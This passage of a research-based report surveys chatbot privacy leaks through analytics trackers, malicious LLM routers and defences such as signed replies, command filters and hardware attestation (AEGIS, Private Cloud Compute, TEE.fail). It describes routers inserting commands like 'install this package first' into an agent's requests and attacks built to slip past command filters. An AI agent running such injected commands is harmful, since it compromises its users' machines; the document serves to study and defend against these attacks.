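The counts of leaking platforms appear to include iAsk twice, for its ordinary and companion modes, while the total of 42 includes it once. This hardly affects the result.

The leak usually comes from how trackers record page views. On a shop's website, a script sends the page's title, such as "Men's Running Shoes", to the analytics company. A chatbot often gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question, so the same script sends that summary. In a closer test of nine leaking platforms, all nine sent the title when the user opened an earlier conversation, and six had already sent the title or the prompt when the user submitted the prompt. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that recorded addresses received it. On two other platforms,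 Microsoft's Clarity, which records how people use a page, read the prompt directly from the text box.

Many trackers could link the conversation to a name. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on eight of them a single company received both the address and the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and ByteDance. Many of the specialised platforms sent the address as a hash, a scrambled version that is always the same for the same address. A company that already has the address can compute its hash and find the match.

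Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so the results might differ for users who live elsewhere or refuse cookies. The results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT and Grok, both among the 21, removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

Other studies found similar disclosures. *Tracking Conversations*, an April 2026 study of 20 chatbots, found that 17 shared information with at least one third party and that three sent the full conversation to Clarity. Two of those three, Genspark and ChatOn, sent only titles in Bekos and colleagues' tests a few weeks later, perhaps because their settings had changed. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined nine services and found that six websites and three of eight Android apps disclosed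 conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. Some of those addresses opened the whole conversation to anyone who had them, so a tracker that received only the address could read it.

In these cases, the user's browser sends the data to the tracker over a properly encrypted connection, without anyone attacking the network, so padding the chatbot's replies doesn't prevent the leak. A platform that does this partly resembles the collaborators that Barnes and colleagues describe. In their account, an attacker has subverted the unwitting collaborator, whereas these platforms installed the scripts themselves and may not have realised what the scripts would collect. The leak counts as an attack only if the threat model treats the tracking company as an adversary. Users can stop much of the leak by blocking tracking scripts, and platforms can stop it by using page titles that don't describe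 the conversation.

### Signed replies and limits on logging

Certificate checks protect users against an impostor but not against an intermediary they have chosen. Liu and colleagues suggest that providers sign their replies. According to Crosley, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and a random number supplied by the customer to stop a router from reusing an old reply. The agent would verify the signature before running any command. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this.

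If the provider signed its replies, the agent could detect a router that changed a tool call on its way back. The signature wouldn't stop the router from reading the conversation, and it wouldn't necessarily reveal changes to the prompt. A router could add "install this package first" to the user's request, and the provider would sign the resulting tool call. For the agent to detect this, the signature would have to cover the request too, so that the agent could compare the signed request with the one it sent.

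Without signatures, an agent can only judge whether a command looks safe. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages. In their simulations it stopped every ordinary attack and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless commands, but it stopped none of the attacks designed to get around it, such as hosting the malicious file on an approved site. A second filter, which looked for unusual commands, caught 89 per cent of simple injections and half of those that swapped one package for another, but wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless commands.

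Neither filter prevents a router from copying prompts. Customers can keep passwords out of the text they send, choose an intermediary they could hold to a contract, and ask it not to keep logs. Deleting logs quickly helps even if the operator is honest, because an intruder who breaks in later can steal only what is still there. But Wu and colleagues note that a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, so a customer can't tell whether it keeps logs by testing the service. A court can also override a promise not to keep them. In 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

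### What attestation proves

Confidential computing tries to replace the operator's promise with evidence from the hardware. The program runs in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. Xie and colleagues used this to build AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read the traffic it forwards. A customer's software checks the router before it sends a prompt:

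1. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program in the enclave.
2. It signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the measurement, a fresh random number and the key that the enclave uses for TLS.
3. The customer's software verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and confirms that its own connection uses the same key.
4. It sends the prompt only if all three checks succeed.

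The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation, and including the key prevents it from showing a genuine attestation while decrypting the connection on another machine.

AEGIS blocked all the types of router attack that Xie and colleagues tested, including secret copying, and added about six milliseconds to each request. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, a June 2026 paper on a similar gateway, reports a simple check in which the prompt, the reply and the provider's key each contained a distinctive marker. An ordinary gateway exposed all three to the operator's business software, while the protected one exposed none.

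Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A program that copies every prompt to a file would produce a valid attestation. The measurement is useful only if someone has inspected the source code and can build the same program from it, which is easier when the program is small. The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has 851 lines.

The operator of AEGIS can still see the length of each request and reply, the timing of the stream and the number of tokens. Without padding or traffic shaping, it learns about as much as a passive network observer, except that the observer has to estimate the token count. The operator can also delay or drop requests. The provider still receives the prompt as readable text, since the enclave protects only the router.

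Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies the idea to the servers that run the model. Apple designed the system so that a user's device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose software measurements appear in a public log. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. It says the servers delete the user's data after replying and give Apple staff no way to read it. A separate company's relay hides the user's network address. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, which produces the measurements.

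In October 2025, researchers broke this kind of hardware protection with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. Some were keys that Intel's systems use for attestation, which let the researchers forge statements that an enclave was genuine. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. Because TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, attestation protects better against a router operator who rents a cloud server than against the company that owns the server.
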